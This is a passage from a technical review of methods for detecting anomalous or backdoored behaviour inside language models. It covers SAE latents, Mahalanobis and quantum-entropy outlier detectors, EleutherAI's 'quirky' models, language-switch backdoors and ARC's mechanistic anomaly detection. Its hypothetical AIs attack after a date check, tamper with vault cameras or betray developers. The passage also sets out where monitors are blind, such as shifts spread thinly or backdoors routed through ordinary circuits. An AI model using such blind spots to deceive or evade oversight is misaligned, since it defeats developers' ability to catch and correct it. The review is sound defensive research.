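SAEs trained on the same data can learn different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. In an SAE with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents also appeared in runs with other starting weights. If a monitor relies on one named latent, that latent may therefore appear in only some training runs, and developers who retrain the SAE may not find it again.

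Latents are less likely to reappear in another run with some sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs than with others. Delisle and Tan looked at the 50 latents whose removal most damaged the language model's predictions. With TopK SAEs, between 5.5% and 90% of these latents reappeared in another run, depending on the model. With the ‖z‖₁ penalty, at least 95% did.

Suresh and colleagues reply that the individual latents may differ, but together they cover the same subspace, meaning the same directions and their combinations. Their energy score doesn't require any particular latent to exist, only that unfamiliar inputs activate more latents or leave a larger error. They repeated the TinyStories experiments with three other random starting points for the SAE and got nearly identical results.

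A shared subspace is weak evidence by itself. An SAE has more latents than the activation space has dimensions, so two unrelated dictionaries could both cover the whole space. For a stricter test, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and selected the latents that reappeared in at most 5% of other runs. The effective dimension of the subspace these latents occupied was only 59% to 65% of the full space's, and the subspace found in one run closely matched those in others. Each of these latents had little individual effect on the reconstruction or on the model's predictions.

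The unstable latents often responded to surface details such as fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation. Typing errors change these details, so many of the extra latents in the TinyStories experiment may have been unstable. The total count could still be similar in every run, as the repeated experiments suggest. The objection applies more strongly to the jailbreak comparison, because its figures of 10.2 and 5.3 refer to 100 particular latents in a single SAE.

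## Outlier detectors on activations

An outlier detector learns only from a trusted set of normal inputs, so it can react to shifts that no probe or named latent was built to find. But harmless differences from the trusted set also raise its score.

### The Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance uses the mean μ of the trusted set's activation vectors and their covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair. For a new vector x, it is

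D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 5, and the covariance is 3, so the two tend to rise and fall together. The inverse covariance matrix then has 5/16 on its diagonal and −3/16 elsewhere. For x = (2, 2), the squared Mahalanobis distance is (20 − 24 + 20)/16 = 1. For x = (2, −2), it is (20 + 24 + 20)/16 = 4. Both points are at a Euclidean distance of 2.83 from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 2, because the second point's coordinates have opposite signs, which is less usual when the covariance is positive.

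The principal components give the same answer. Along (1, 1)/√2, the trusted vectors have a standard deviation of 2.83, so the first point is one standard deviation out. Along (1, −1)/√2, the standard deviation is 1.41, so the second point is two standard deviations out. With more coordinates, D² is the sum of the squares of these distances, in standard deviations, over all the principal components. This is the sum-of-squares test applied after dividing each component by its standard deviation among the trusted vectors.

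This makes it good at adding up weak deviations. A shift of 0.3 standard deviations in each of 4,096 components raises D² by 369, although no single component looks unusual. If the readings follow bell curves, D² averages 4,096 on normal inputs, with a standard deviation of about 91, so the rise is easy to detect.

However, every direction adds noise to the sum, whether or not the activations shift along it. At a 1% false-positive rate, a shift must be 18.4 standard deviations to be detected 90% of the time using the full distance. If designers knew that the shift lay within 100 particular components and measured the distance only there, 7.9 standard deviations would be enough.

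### When the trusted set is too small

The covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million distinct entries to estimate. If the trusted set has no more inputs than coordinates, the estimated matrix has no inverse, because the trusted vectors don't vary at all in some directions.

One solution is to keep only the directions in which the trusted inputs' activations vary. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) did this for one of their scores in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. With 1,000 trusted inputs, this method keeps 999 of the 4,096 dimensions, and a randomly oriented shift loses about three quarters of its squared length. Another solution is to add a small constant to the variance in every direction. This keeps all the directions, but the constant is only a guess at how much normal inputs vary in the directions where the trusted inputs don't.

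Even when there are somewhat more trusted inputs than coordinates, the estimated variance is by chance too low in some directions, and dividing by it exaggerates ordinary deviations. With 8,192 trusted inputs, D² averages about 4,096 on those inputs but about 8,200 on new normal ones, so a threshold set on the trusted inputs would flag almost every new input. Setting the threshold on fresh normal inputs corrects the false alarms, but the detector still loses power. The shift then has to be about 22 standard deviations long to be detected, instead of 18.4, and about 35 if there are only 10% more trusted inputs than coordinates.

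### Local outlier factor and quantum entropy

The local outlier factor compares the density of trusted vectors around a new vector with the density around its nearest trusted neighbours. This helps when the trusted vectors form several clusters and their overall mean lies in an empty region between them. But it doesn't remove the noise from irrelevant directions. In 4,096 independent coordinates with a standard deviation of 1, two normal vectors are typically 90.5 apart, give or take 1, and shifting one of them by a length of 5 increases that distance by only 0.14.

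Quantum entropy scoring looks at a whole batch of new inputs. Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, designed it for outliers that look ordinary one at a time but together bias the data. In the version used on language models, developers first rescale the batch so that normal inputs would have a variance of 1 in every direction. They then calculate the batch's covariance matrix C and score each input by

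(x − m)ᵀ U (x − m), where U = exp(αC) / tr exp(αC).

Here m is a mean vector, and U gives a direction with variance v a weight proportional to e^(αv). At α = 0, every direction has equal weight and the score is a sum of squares divided by d. As α grows, the score depends increasingly on the direction with the largest variance. If one direction has a variance of 2 and the other 4,095 have a variance of 1, α = 10 gives the first direction 84% of the total weight.

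A batch of inputs can reveal a shift that is too weak to detect in a single input. Suppose that half of 1,000 inputs contain the same shift of length 5, spread over 4,096 coordinates. The direction of largest variance in the batch then has a cosine of about 0.74 with the true shift. If the inputs were labeled, subtracting one group's average from the other's would give about 0.78, so labels would help only a little. But if only 1% of the inputs contain the shift, the detector needs a batch of about 67,000 before it can start to distinguish the shift's direction from noise.

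### Harmful text as an outlier

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) fitted outlier detectors to about 206,000 safe examples for each of six language models in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*. They tested the detectors on harmful requests, toxic language and jailbreaks, using the activation vector at the last token of the model's response. On the five larger models, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.91. At a 5% false-positive rate, it caught 41% to 64% of the unsafe examples, while a linear probe trained on labelled unsafe examples caught 91% to 96%.

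Unfamiliar harmless text was a bigger problem. Chen and colleagues' own detector uses a selection of SAE latents to measure a text's distance from the nearest cluster of safe examples. When they added harmless text from two sources missing from the trusted set, its AUROC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75. On three of the six models it was below 0.5, so the detector tended to rate new harmless text as more abnormal than harmful text. Adjusting the score in each cluster with 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data raised the AUROC above 0.96. But this adjustment requires examples of harm, and the main attraction of the original method is that it doesn't.

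The results also show that irrelevant directions can make detection worse. Scoring only the most frequently active latents, instead of all of them, raised the AUROC by 0.12 on GPT-oss 20B and by 0.09 on Gemma 4 26B, and made almost no difference on the other models. However, the restricted score can't detect a shift spread across the latents it leaves out.

### EleutherAI's "quirky" models

In these tests, the unsafe text differed from the trusted text both in subject and in how the model processed it. Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, built a test in which the subject stays the same but how the model answers changes.

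In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models on 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it named Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. In a task about whether one sentence implies another, he checks only for words such as "not" and "nobody".

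A detector trained only on Alice's easy questions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. It could have done this just by detecting that Alice's name was missing, so Johnston and colleagues built a harder test with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted set contained only the easiest quarter of the questions, answered in Alice's way, with four of the Alice-like names. The test set contained the hardest quarter, with both kinds of behaviour and 24 names that weren't in the trusted set. Every test input was unfamiliar in some respect, and the detector had to identify those where the model was using Bob's rule.

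The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each task. "Online" detectors had access only to the trusted set, while "offline" detectors could also use the unlabelled test inputs as a batch, as quantum entropy does. Besides activations, they tried estimates of how much each part of the network affected the answer, a probe for common misconceptions, and a check on whether rephrasing the question changed the answer.

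Quantum entropy did best on both models, with an average AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. These figures combine the scores from several layers. AUROC was much higher on some tasks than on others.

| Task | Mistral, quantum entropy | Llama, quantum entropy | Llama, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (five tasks) | 1.00 (four tasks) | 1.00 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
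| Hemisphere of a city | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Population of a city | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Science questions | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

On Llama, detection was essentially perfect for arithmetic and below 0.8 for everything else. But Llama hadn't properly learned Bob's behaviour on three of the tasks (hemisphere, implication and science), so there was little abnormal behaviour to find. Without those three, Llama's average score with quantum entropy would be 0.90. The science questions were also a poor test, because almost all the easy ones had the answer "true" and almost all the hard ones "false".

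Some of the good results are also doubtful. Detection was perfect on modular addition even though Mistral hardly learned Bob's behaviour on that task, so the detector was probably reacting to the names.

More elaborate descriptions of the activations didn't improve detection. EleutherAI tried SAE latents and a normalising flow, a network trained to turn the complicated distribution of activations into a simple one. On Llama, the best score from each had an average AUROC of 0.737, compared with 0.741 for the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. The detectors also succeeded and failed on the same tasks. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance and of a count of SAE latents that had never been active on trusted inputs had a correlation of 0.99.

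The estimates of each part's effect on the answer were more independent. They were worse on average, but on Mistral's implication task they reached an AUROC above 0.9, while the Mahalanobis distance on activations reached 0.57. The model therefore contained evidence of the change that the distance did not detect. Limiting the distance to the leading principal components removes noise, but in EleutherAI's first update on this work it lowered Mistral's average AUROC from 0.871 to 0.796, so the less active components evidently contained useful evidence.

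The same update describes a small trial on images altered to fool a classifier, a case closer to the many small contributions discussed earlier. The Mahalanobis distance detected these images with an AUROC of about 0.8 for an ordinary classifier, but did no better than guessing for one trained to resist them.

### The distance between the two groups

To understand why detection failed on some tasks, Johnston and colleagues measured how far apart the two kinds of behaviour were inside the model. For each layer, they calculated

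S = |μ_Alice − μ_Bob|² / Tr(Σ),

where the numerator is the squared distance between the centres of the two groups, and Tr(Σ) is the total variance of all the test activations, added up over the coordinates. Calculating S requires labels, so it can explain a detector's results but can't serve as a detector itself.

This separation ratio largely predicted how well the Mahalanobis distance worked. Detection was never good where the ratio was below 0.01, and rarely poor where it was above 0.1, apart from the science questions. EleutherAI's second update mentions three cases, all in certain layers of Mistral, where detection was fairly good despite a low ratio.

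A sum of squares should behave roughly this way. In 4,096 independent coordinates with a variance of 1, a ratio of 0.01 corresponds to a shift of length 6.4, which the squared distance would detect with an AUROC of only 0.62. A ratio of 0.1 corresponds to a shift of length about 20, which it would detect with an AUROC above 0.99. The close match is partly luck, since real coordinates are neither independent nor equally variable.

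Llama had lower separation than Mistral, but on some tasks it still clearly changed its answers when the name changed. EleutherAI calls this behaviour "unambiguously quirky", although it was weaker than Mistral's, and concludes that a model can develop practically important abnormal behaviour that these detectors don't reliably catch. Separation in the outputs also explained only 9% of the variation in separation between the activations, so the size of the change in a model's outputs was a poor guide to the size of the change inside. This would be expected if a fairly small shift in activations can have a large effect when it lines up with the weights of later layers. EleutherAI found the results discouraging and set aside its work on anomaly detection.

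Low separation doesn't prove that the change was thinly spread. In the example above, a shift of 6.4 gives the same ratio whether it lies in one coordinate or is divided equally among all 4,096. The ratio can also be low because a few coordinates vary enormously, as in the models that Delisle and Tan studied. If a single direction accounted for 99.9% of the variance and the others each had a variance of 1, the ratio would stay below 0.01 for any shift shorter than about 200. That includes a shift that moved one ordinary coordinate 100 standard deviations from its mean. And if abnormal inputs shift in many different directions, the centres can stay close together while individual inputs move a long way.

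The count of new SAE latents did no better than the Mahalanobis distance, though it should have if Bob's behaviour had reliably activated even one or two latents that were inactive on trusted inputs. This is only weak evidence that the change was spread across many weak activations, because the shift could have been concentrated in latents that were already active, and the researchers had trained the SAE on the original Llama model, before it learned Bob's behaviour.

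### Pooling many inputs

If the same shift recurs, a monitor can average the activation vectors of several inputs before testing them. Averaging N independent inputs divides the noise in each coordinate by √N and leaves the shift unchanged, so the shift becomes √N times as long relative to the noise. In the earlier example with 10,000 coordinates, the sum-of-squares test has 90% power against a shift of length 22.8. Reaching the same power for an evenly spread shift of length 6.2 requires averaging (22.8/6.2)² ≈ 14 inputs.

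The monitor has to average the vectors before squaring them. If it calculates a sum of squares for each input and then adds up the scores, it needs about 180 inputs to reach the same power, because squaring removes the signs the shifts share.

Pooling scores can still be useful. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model with a backdoor triggered by Harry Potter, in which an anomaly score was averaged within each of 518 groups of ten prompts. The group averages closely followed a bell curve, and the Harry Potter group stood out.

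Averaging vectors doesn't help if each input shifts in its own random direction, because the shifts then cancel as fast as the noise does. Averaging also takes more inputs if the shift is rare. If only one input in ten contains it, the average shift is a tenth as long, and the monitor needs about 1,350 inputs instead of 14. An operator who has to stop the first harmful output can't wait for even 14 inputs.

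Averaging many inputs also makes harmless differences easier to detect. Inputs on the same topic may share a small shift away from the trusted mean. Averaging 520 of them makes a shift of length 1 as detectable as a shift of length 22.8 in a single input, which is enough to raise an alarm nine times in ten. If developers estimate the trusted mean from 10,000 inputs, the estimate itself has an error of about length 1. A monitor that pools many inputs therefore needs a trusted set that has more than 10,000 inputs and closely matches the inputs it will see.

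### Backdoors that use ordinary circuits

Keenan and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance as a baseline, and it did little better than guessing on some backdoors in language models. One possible reason is that a backdoor can work through parts of the model that are also active on normal inputs.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues studied this in Gaperon, a family of models whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during training. Three Latin words switch the model from English to French, and another three switch it to German. To find the attention heads responsible (components that move information between tokens), the researchers ran the model with a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the foreign text became. They also identified the heads that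 matter most for ordinary French or German text.

Three to six of the ten most important heads for the trigger were also among the ten most important for the language itself, depending on the model's size and the language. Two randomly chosen sets of ten would usually share none. The most important shared head also tended to produce similar outputs in both situations. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that detectors of out-of-distribution activations can miss such triggers, because activity that is normal for French text doesn't look abnormal when a trigger causes it.

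They didn't run an outlier detector, so the blind spot is an inference. French activity in the middle of an English text could still be an unusual combination of ordinary parts, and the Mahalanobis distance responds to such combinations, as it does to the point (2, −2) above.

A later study by some of the same researchers, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026), followed the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. In most of the middle and late layers, a probe trained to distinguish French from English classified the triggered text as English. But corrupting the activation vector at the trigger's last token, in any layer, almost completely prevented the switch to French, so the signal was still present. It joined the model's normal processing of French only in the last layer. An outlier detector on the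 middle layers might therefore be able to detect the signal in a direction that the language probe doesn't measure.

In the early layers, the trigger's effect was spread across many attention heads. No single head contributed more than about 3% of it, and the top ten together contributed only 20% to 25%. A monitor that checked heads one at a time could easily miss all of them. Their outputs add up in the activation vector of a single token, so a monitor that reads that vector receives the combined shift. An outlier detector's success would depend on how large this shift is compared with normal variation, which Kulumba and colleagues didn't measure.

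## Mechanistic anomaly detection: asking whether an output arose for the usual reason

An outlier detector can only catch a shift that is large compared with normal variation. In mechanistic anomaly detection, as the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed it in 2022, developers first explain why a model behaves as it does on a trusted set of inputs. When the same behaviour appears on a new input, they ask how much of it that explanation covers. In principle, this method could flag an internal change of any size that altered the reason for the output, and ignore changes that didn't.

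ARC's proposal for mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano wrote up from joint work with Mark Xu, is to check whether an output arose for the usual reason. Nobody has built it yet. Johnston and colleagues used the same name for their experiments on quirky models, but most of their detectors measured how unusual the activations were.

### The diamond in the vault

In ARC's main example, several cameras film a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what they will show over the next hour. The owners want to use these predictions to choose a plan that protects the diamond. But the model might predict the same pictures for a plan that protects the diamond and for one that lets a thief take it and tampers with the cameras. The diamond stands for something more important, such as people who look safe on every sensor.

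The two predictions look identical, so the owners have to examine how the model arrived at them. In the predicted pictures on the trusted set, millions of pixels form a diamond that looks consistent from different camera angles and hardly changes between frames. If the model simulates physics, the explanation for these regularities might be that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames, the picture stays the same, but the usual explanation no longer applies because the original atoms are gone.

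More generally, let f(x) be a number that measures the behaviour on input x, and let E[f] be its average on the trusted set. For a new input x*, the method estimates how much of f(x*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that make f vary on the trusted set. Behaviour can be normal in this sense even when the input is unusual, as when a model uses its usual method to add two numbers larger than any it has seen.

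In an interview with Filan (2023), Xu discusses an AI that is trained until day 40. It checks the date every day, behaves well before day 50 and attacks afterwards. Any good explanation of its behaviour in training has to include that the check always gave the same answer. On day 50 the answer changes and the explanation no longer holds, possibly before the AI has done anything visible. The result of the check might be one small number among millions, which an outlier detector could easily miss. Comparing it with the explanation would reveal the change, as long as the explanation includes that number.

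### Two gliders that look like one

ARC's second example comes from the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that change according to fixed rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. ARC imagines sensors at positions (25, 25) and (75, 75), so a glider that passes the first reaches the second 200 steps later. In the trusted set, whenever the sensors fire 200 steps apart, a single glider has crossed both. In a later input, two separate gliders happen to hit the sensors with the same delay.

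Each glider and each sensor reading is ordinary, and only the connection between them is missing. ARC also describes a square detector that fires because four unrelated lines happen to lie in the right places.

Xu answers that an explanation can leave out rare coincidences. Suppose each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps, and the 200-step pattern occurs on 0.01% of steps. If the sensors were independent, the pattern would occur on only 0.0001% of steps, so coincidences produce about 1% of the patterns. An explanation that mentions only single gliders still explains the other 99%, but it doesn't explain the pattern on the input with two gliders. When part of an explanation hardly matters on average but is essential for one input, that suggests something unusual has happened.

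The same reasoning could apply to many weak activations. In the earlier example of interference, fifty weakly active features jointly activated a target feature. If those fifty are rarely active together on trusted inputs, an explanation of the target's normal activity can omit that combination, and it will then fail to cover a new input where they are. But nobody could list every combination of fifty features out of thousands, so the explanation would need a general assumption about the combinations nobody has examined.

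### Scoring an input by its reasons

A model may produce the same behaviour for many reasons, and developers can't be sure that the trusted set contains no bad ones. ARC therefore proposes a cautious scoring rule, which is easiest to understand when the reasons are entirely separate.

Suppose that reason i accounts for a share pᵢ of the behaviour on the trusted set. The developers don't know which reasons are bad, but they have prepared the set carefully enough to believe that the bad ones account for no more than a small share ε in total. They call a set of reasons S plausibly good if it explains at least 1 − ε of the behaviour. If reason i accounts for a share qᵢ of the behaviour on the new input, the score is

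min Σ qᵢ over i in S, taken over all sets S with Σ pᵢ ≥ 1 − ε.

The score is thus the least of the behaviour that any plausibly good set explains. A low score means the behaviour could be due entirely to reasons the developers have no grounds to trust.

Suppose ε is 2% and 100 reasons each account for 1% of the behaviour on the trusted set. A plausibly good set can then leave out any two of them. If the reasons behind the behaviour on the new input contribute equally, the score depends on how many there are.

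| Reasons at work on the new input | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 0% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 80% |
| 100 | 98% |

Even if all 100 reasons are good, an input that relies on only one of them scores 0 and raises an alarm, while an input that relies equally on all of them passes with 98%.

The score can still flag a bad cause that is spread across many small contributions. If the bad reasons together account for at most ε of the behaviour on the trusted set, one of the plausibly good sets leaves them all out, so the score can't exceed the share that good reasons contribute on the new input. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of tampering, each responsible for 0.001% of the behaviour on the trusted set and 0.1% on a new input. A monitor that looked for one large contribution would find none. But the 1,000 kinds together account for 1% of the trusted behaviour and all of the behaviour on the new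 input. If ε is at least 1%, a plausibly good set can leave them all out, and the input scores 0.

A harmful effect could, however, pass if it came from using many *common* reasons slightly more than usual. If no reason contributes more than r times its usual share, the reasons left out can cover at most rε of the behaviour. With r = 3 and ε = 2%, the score is at least 94%. Catching the effect would require the explanation to include the combination as a separate reason, as it does for the two gliders.

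### When the good reasons are tiny

The rule's false alarms come from normal behaviour with many small causes. ARC's example is a billion equally important factors, perhaps a billion kinds of object permanence, with ε set to one in a billion. If the diamond appears safe because of just one of them, the rule can't distinguish that factor from tampering.

One remedy is a smaller ε. In the example with 100 reasons, no reason could be left out if ε were 0.5%, and an input that relied on any one of them would score 100%. But the developers would need a trusted set in which bad reasons account for less than 0.5% of the behaviour. With a billion factors, that share would have to be below one in a billion.

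The other remedy is to ask the AI for a range of plans whose reasons match the normal mix. A batch of 100 plans, each relying on a different reason, would score 98% as a whole, even though each plan would score 0 alone. This helps little when an operator needs to approve one plan now.

Xu suggests to Filan a simpler scheme for inputs that keep coming from the same source, which is to allow every mechanism that occurred on the trusted set and flag all others. With a million trusted inputs, Xu expects a false-positive rate of around one in a million. The scheme works if there are few rare mechanisms. The chance that a mechanism with probability p is absent from the trusted set but occurs on the next input is p(1 − p)^1,000,000, which is at most about 0.37 in a million. A thousand rare mechanisms could therefore raise the false-positive rate to about 370 in a million. With a billion equally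 likely mechanisms, a million trusted inputs would cover only about 0.1% of them, and the scheme would flag nearly everything.

The results also depend on what counts as a separate reason. ARC wants developers to choose reasons as they would pick terms from a sum, without tailoring any reason to a particular case. Otherwise, a developer could replace "objects stay where they are" with "objects stay where they are, except on this input". The new version explains the trusted set just as well but fails on the input being tested, so every input would score 0.

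### Surprise accounting

The scoring rule needs an explanation to start from. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), by Jacob Hilton, proposes a way to measure how good an explanation is.

ARC doesn't expect anyone to prove much about a large neural network, because a proof has to allow for every possible interaction between its parts, including accidental ones. In the earlier example of 4,096 small products, a proof without information about the signs would have to allow for a total as large as 3.2. A *heuristic explanation* assumes that quantities are unrelated until somebody points out a connection. It would give a typical total of about 0.05, an estimate that could be revised later. If the signs agree on some input, the total is far larger than expected, which is evidence of a connection missing from the explanation.

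Surprise accounting measures improbability in bits. An outcome with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p), so a coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit. The quantity to minimise is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The first part counts the coincidences in the explanation, which is similar to counting its free choices. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given the explanation. An explanation that lists every case separately may reduce the second part to zero, but it makes the first part large.

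Hilton's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. The same eight inputs feed two halves of the circuit, and a final gate combines the two results. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of input values.

| What the explanation includes | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
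| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output is like a coin toss, so 256 results of TRUE take 256 bits to describe. The last gate is an OR, which gives TRUE for three of the four combinations of its two inputs. Noticing this shortens the description to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415, bits per output, plus 1 bit to specify that the gate is an OR rather than an AND.

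The next step compares 15 pairs of matching positions in the two halves. In the first layer, exactly one position in each pair has a NOT gate, while in later layers both have one or neither does. This pattern takes 15 bits to specify. It makes the two halves disagree slightly more often than chance, which raises the probability of TRUE from 75% to 78.125% and saves barely enough bits to offset those 15. Finally, wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR. Specifying this for the seven pairs takes 7 bits and completes the explanation. The two halves always give opposite answers, so one of them must be TRUE.

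Adding up surprises lets many small improbabilities count as one large one. A single TRUE with a probability of 75% is unremarkable, but if the outputs were independent, 256 of them in a row would have a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁶, which is too low to attribute to chance.

### From an explanation to a monitor

ARC outlines how this might work for a neural network. Developers would set up a general explanation with adjustable parameters, perhaps a model of the network's activations, and tune the parameters to minimise total surprise. They would do this while training the network, partly so that the explanation could account for any backdoor that training introduced. They could then use the tuned explanation to look for anomalies.

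Several steps are missing from this outline. Surprise accounting rates an explanation over a set of inputs, but a monitor needs a score for each input. A natural score would be the number of bits that an input's activations add, given the explanation. Its usefulness would depend on the explanation's quality. Suppose a fault made Hilton's circuit output FALSE. If the explanation mentioned only the final OR gate, that output would have a surprise of 2 bits, the same as two heads in a row, whereas the complete explanation rules it out.

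The monitor would also have to score internal steps, since an abnormal process can produce a normal output. If a fault made both halves of the circuit TRUE, the output would still be TRUE. The complete explanation requires the halves to disagree, so the monitor could detect the fault only by checking them.

Summing bits over thousands of activations can have the same drawback as summing squares. If a crude explanation assumes that 4,096 coordinates follow independent bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, a reading z has a surprise of about 0.72z² bits, plus a constant, so the total is the sum of squares in different units. A shift of length 5 adds about 18 bits, while the total for ordinary inputs varies by about 65 bits.

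If a better explanation predicted each normal reading ten times more precisely, but didn't predict the shift, the same shift would add about 1,800 bits, while normal variation would still be about 65 bits. Surprise accounting could detect changes spread across many weak activations that the Mahalanobis distance misses, but only with a much better explanation of normal activity. Developers would also have to set a threshold using fresh normal inputs and calculate the score fast enough to use it while the model was running.

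### Harmless reasons that are new

In its original proposal, ARC raised a problem that would remain even with a perfect explanation of the trusted set. If the trusted set contains no attempts to steal the diamond, a clever defence against a thief and tampering with the cameras are both new reasons for the diamond to appear safe, so the detector may flag either one.

ARC thinks this might be acceptable when the aim is to catch a deceptive model. The operator could stop the model, examine the case, and retrain the model if necessary. The problem is more serious when the owners want the AI to protect the diamond in ways nobody has used before.

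ARC's proposed solution uses two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. A set of reasons must still explain at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases where both sensors show the diamond, and it must now also explain each sensor's reading on the new input separately. The score is the lowest degree to which any set meeting these conditions explains why *both* sensors show the diamond.

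Suppose the AI stops a thief. To explain either sensor's reading, the set has to include the defence that kept the diamond in place. To explain the trusted set, it has to include the fact that a diamond in place affects both sensors. Together, these explain why both sensors show the diamond, so the defence passes. If the AI tampers with the sensors instead, the set can include one cause for the camera's reading and another for the plate's, but leave out the fact that the two coincide. Nothing in the set then explains why both sensors show a diamond, so the input fails. As with the two gliders, separate causes happen to produce matching results.

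Xu gives Filan an example with five levers, each of which costs a dollar to pull. The first three together build a wall that stops the thief. The fourth and fifth each switch on one of the two sensors. A search for the cheapest way to turn on both sensors finds the last two levers, which cost $2 instead of $3 for the wall. The two-sensor rule should reject that plan and accept the wall. ARC considered this approach plausible for simple kinds of explanation but put most of the work aside until it had a better theory of explanation.

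### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, wrote a series of essays on the obstacles to ARC's plans. ARC recommends them to readers who want to understand the objections.

Matolcsi expects frequent false alarms about things that are new but harmless. For example, if a thief brought an unfamiliar kind of drill, the AI's response could count as a new mechanism. Other researchers at ARC expected this problem only in stranger situations, such as a battle between swarms of tiny robots. Matolcsi doubts that this disagreement means much while nobody knows what the detection algorithm would look like.

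The later version of the two-sensor idea relies on sensor tampering being fragile. If an AI carries out only half of its tampering, one camera may show the diamond while another shows an empty vault. If it carries out only half of an honest defence, the diamond might be lost, but the cameras would still agree. A monitor could therefore remove parts of a plan and check whether the predicted pictures become inconsistent.

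Matolcsi finds this clever but incomplete. A 40-step plan has more than a trillion subsets of steps, although an efficient search might avoid checking them all. An AI could also hire people to do the tampering, and removing half of the hiring steps might only make the whole scheme fail. The method can reject honest plans too. If a thief attacks the cameras and the AI defends them, removing half of the defence leaves some cameras working and others under the thief's control, so their pictures don't match. ARC has acknowledged this weakness and has no solution.

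Another objection is that a betrayal may arise for the usual reason. If a model behaves well in training to gain power, and later betrays its developers to gain power, its reason is arguably the same throughout. Developers could define the usual reason narrowly enough to exclude the betrayal, but that definition may also exclude many harmless responses. ARC's original proposal suggests separating the cases by what makes the model's answers vary. On the trusted set, they vary because its beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. In a betrayal, they vary because of its strategy. This distinction is reasonable, but it assumes that developers can find the decision to answer honestly inside the network.

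Matolcsi worries most about how much remains to be invented. Some regularities have no deeper explanation inside a model. For example, a model writes "Obama" after "Barack" because the words appear in that order in its training data. If we can accept this as a basic fact in an explanation, we need some principle for rejecting "the model behaves well when asked" as another. Matolcsi knew of no such principle in 2025 and put the chance of ARC's ambitious plans succeeding at about zero.

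Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC now has a clearer answer. An explanation may take facts about the *data* as given, but it must account for everything the model computes from them. Those facts should also be simple where possible. "Obama" following "Barack" is simple, while the claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself. This answers the objection in principle, but it is not yet a method that works on trained networks. Another ARC researcher agreed that false positives were among the most serious problems, and argued that a working theory of explanations would be valuable even without its use in anomaly detection.

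### ARC's research in 2026

Mechanistic anomaly detection is no longer central to ARC's work. In 2026, ARC researcher Mike Winer, giving a personal view, listed it as an optional part of the plan and said it was mostly on hold. According to Winer, nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. Many of Winer's colleagues remain optimistic that it is possible.

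ARC's main plan is now to estimate from a network's weights how often it would do something catastrophic, and then train the network to lower that estimate. For simple networks with random weights, ARC has an algorithm that calculates the statistics of each layer's activations from those of the previous layer. It estimates the network's average output more efficiently than running the network on random inputs. Trained networks are harder because their weights contain structure, and Winer says ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to describe this structure in a form the algorithm can use. ARC's recent posts are mostly about estimation methods, and one announces a public contest to improve them.

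This research still has to deal with effects spread across many parts of a network. Winer points out that a single neuron can't contain a deceptive plan, but that checking neurons one at a time would still fail because the plan could exist in their interactions. The aim is to divide the network's computation into pieces that are individually simple and can't combine to produce a bad result. In practice, this often means looking for terms that are uncorrelated with one another.

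In *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), Christiano, who had just become ARC's executive director, describes its plan as two bets. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than producing the behaviour, which he gives less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Defining good behaviour by its causes has had little recent attention, because he expects the main difficulty to be finding explanations at all.

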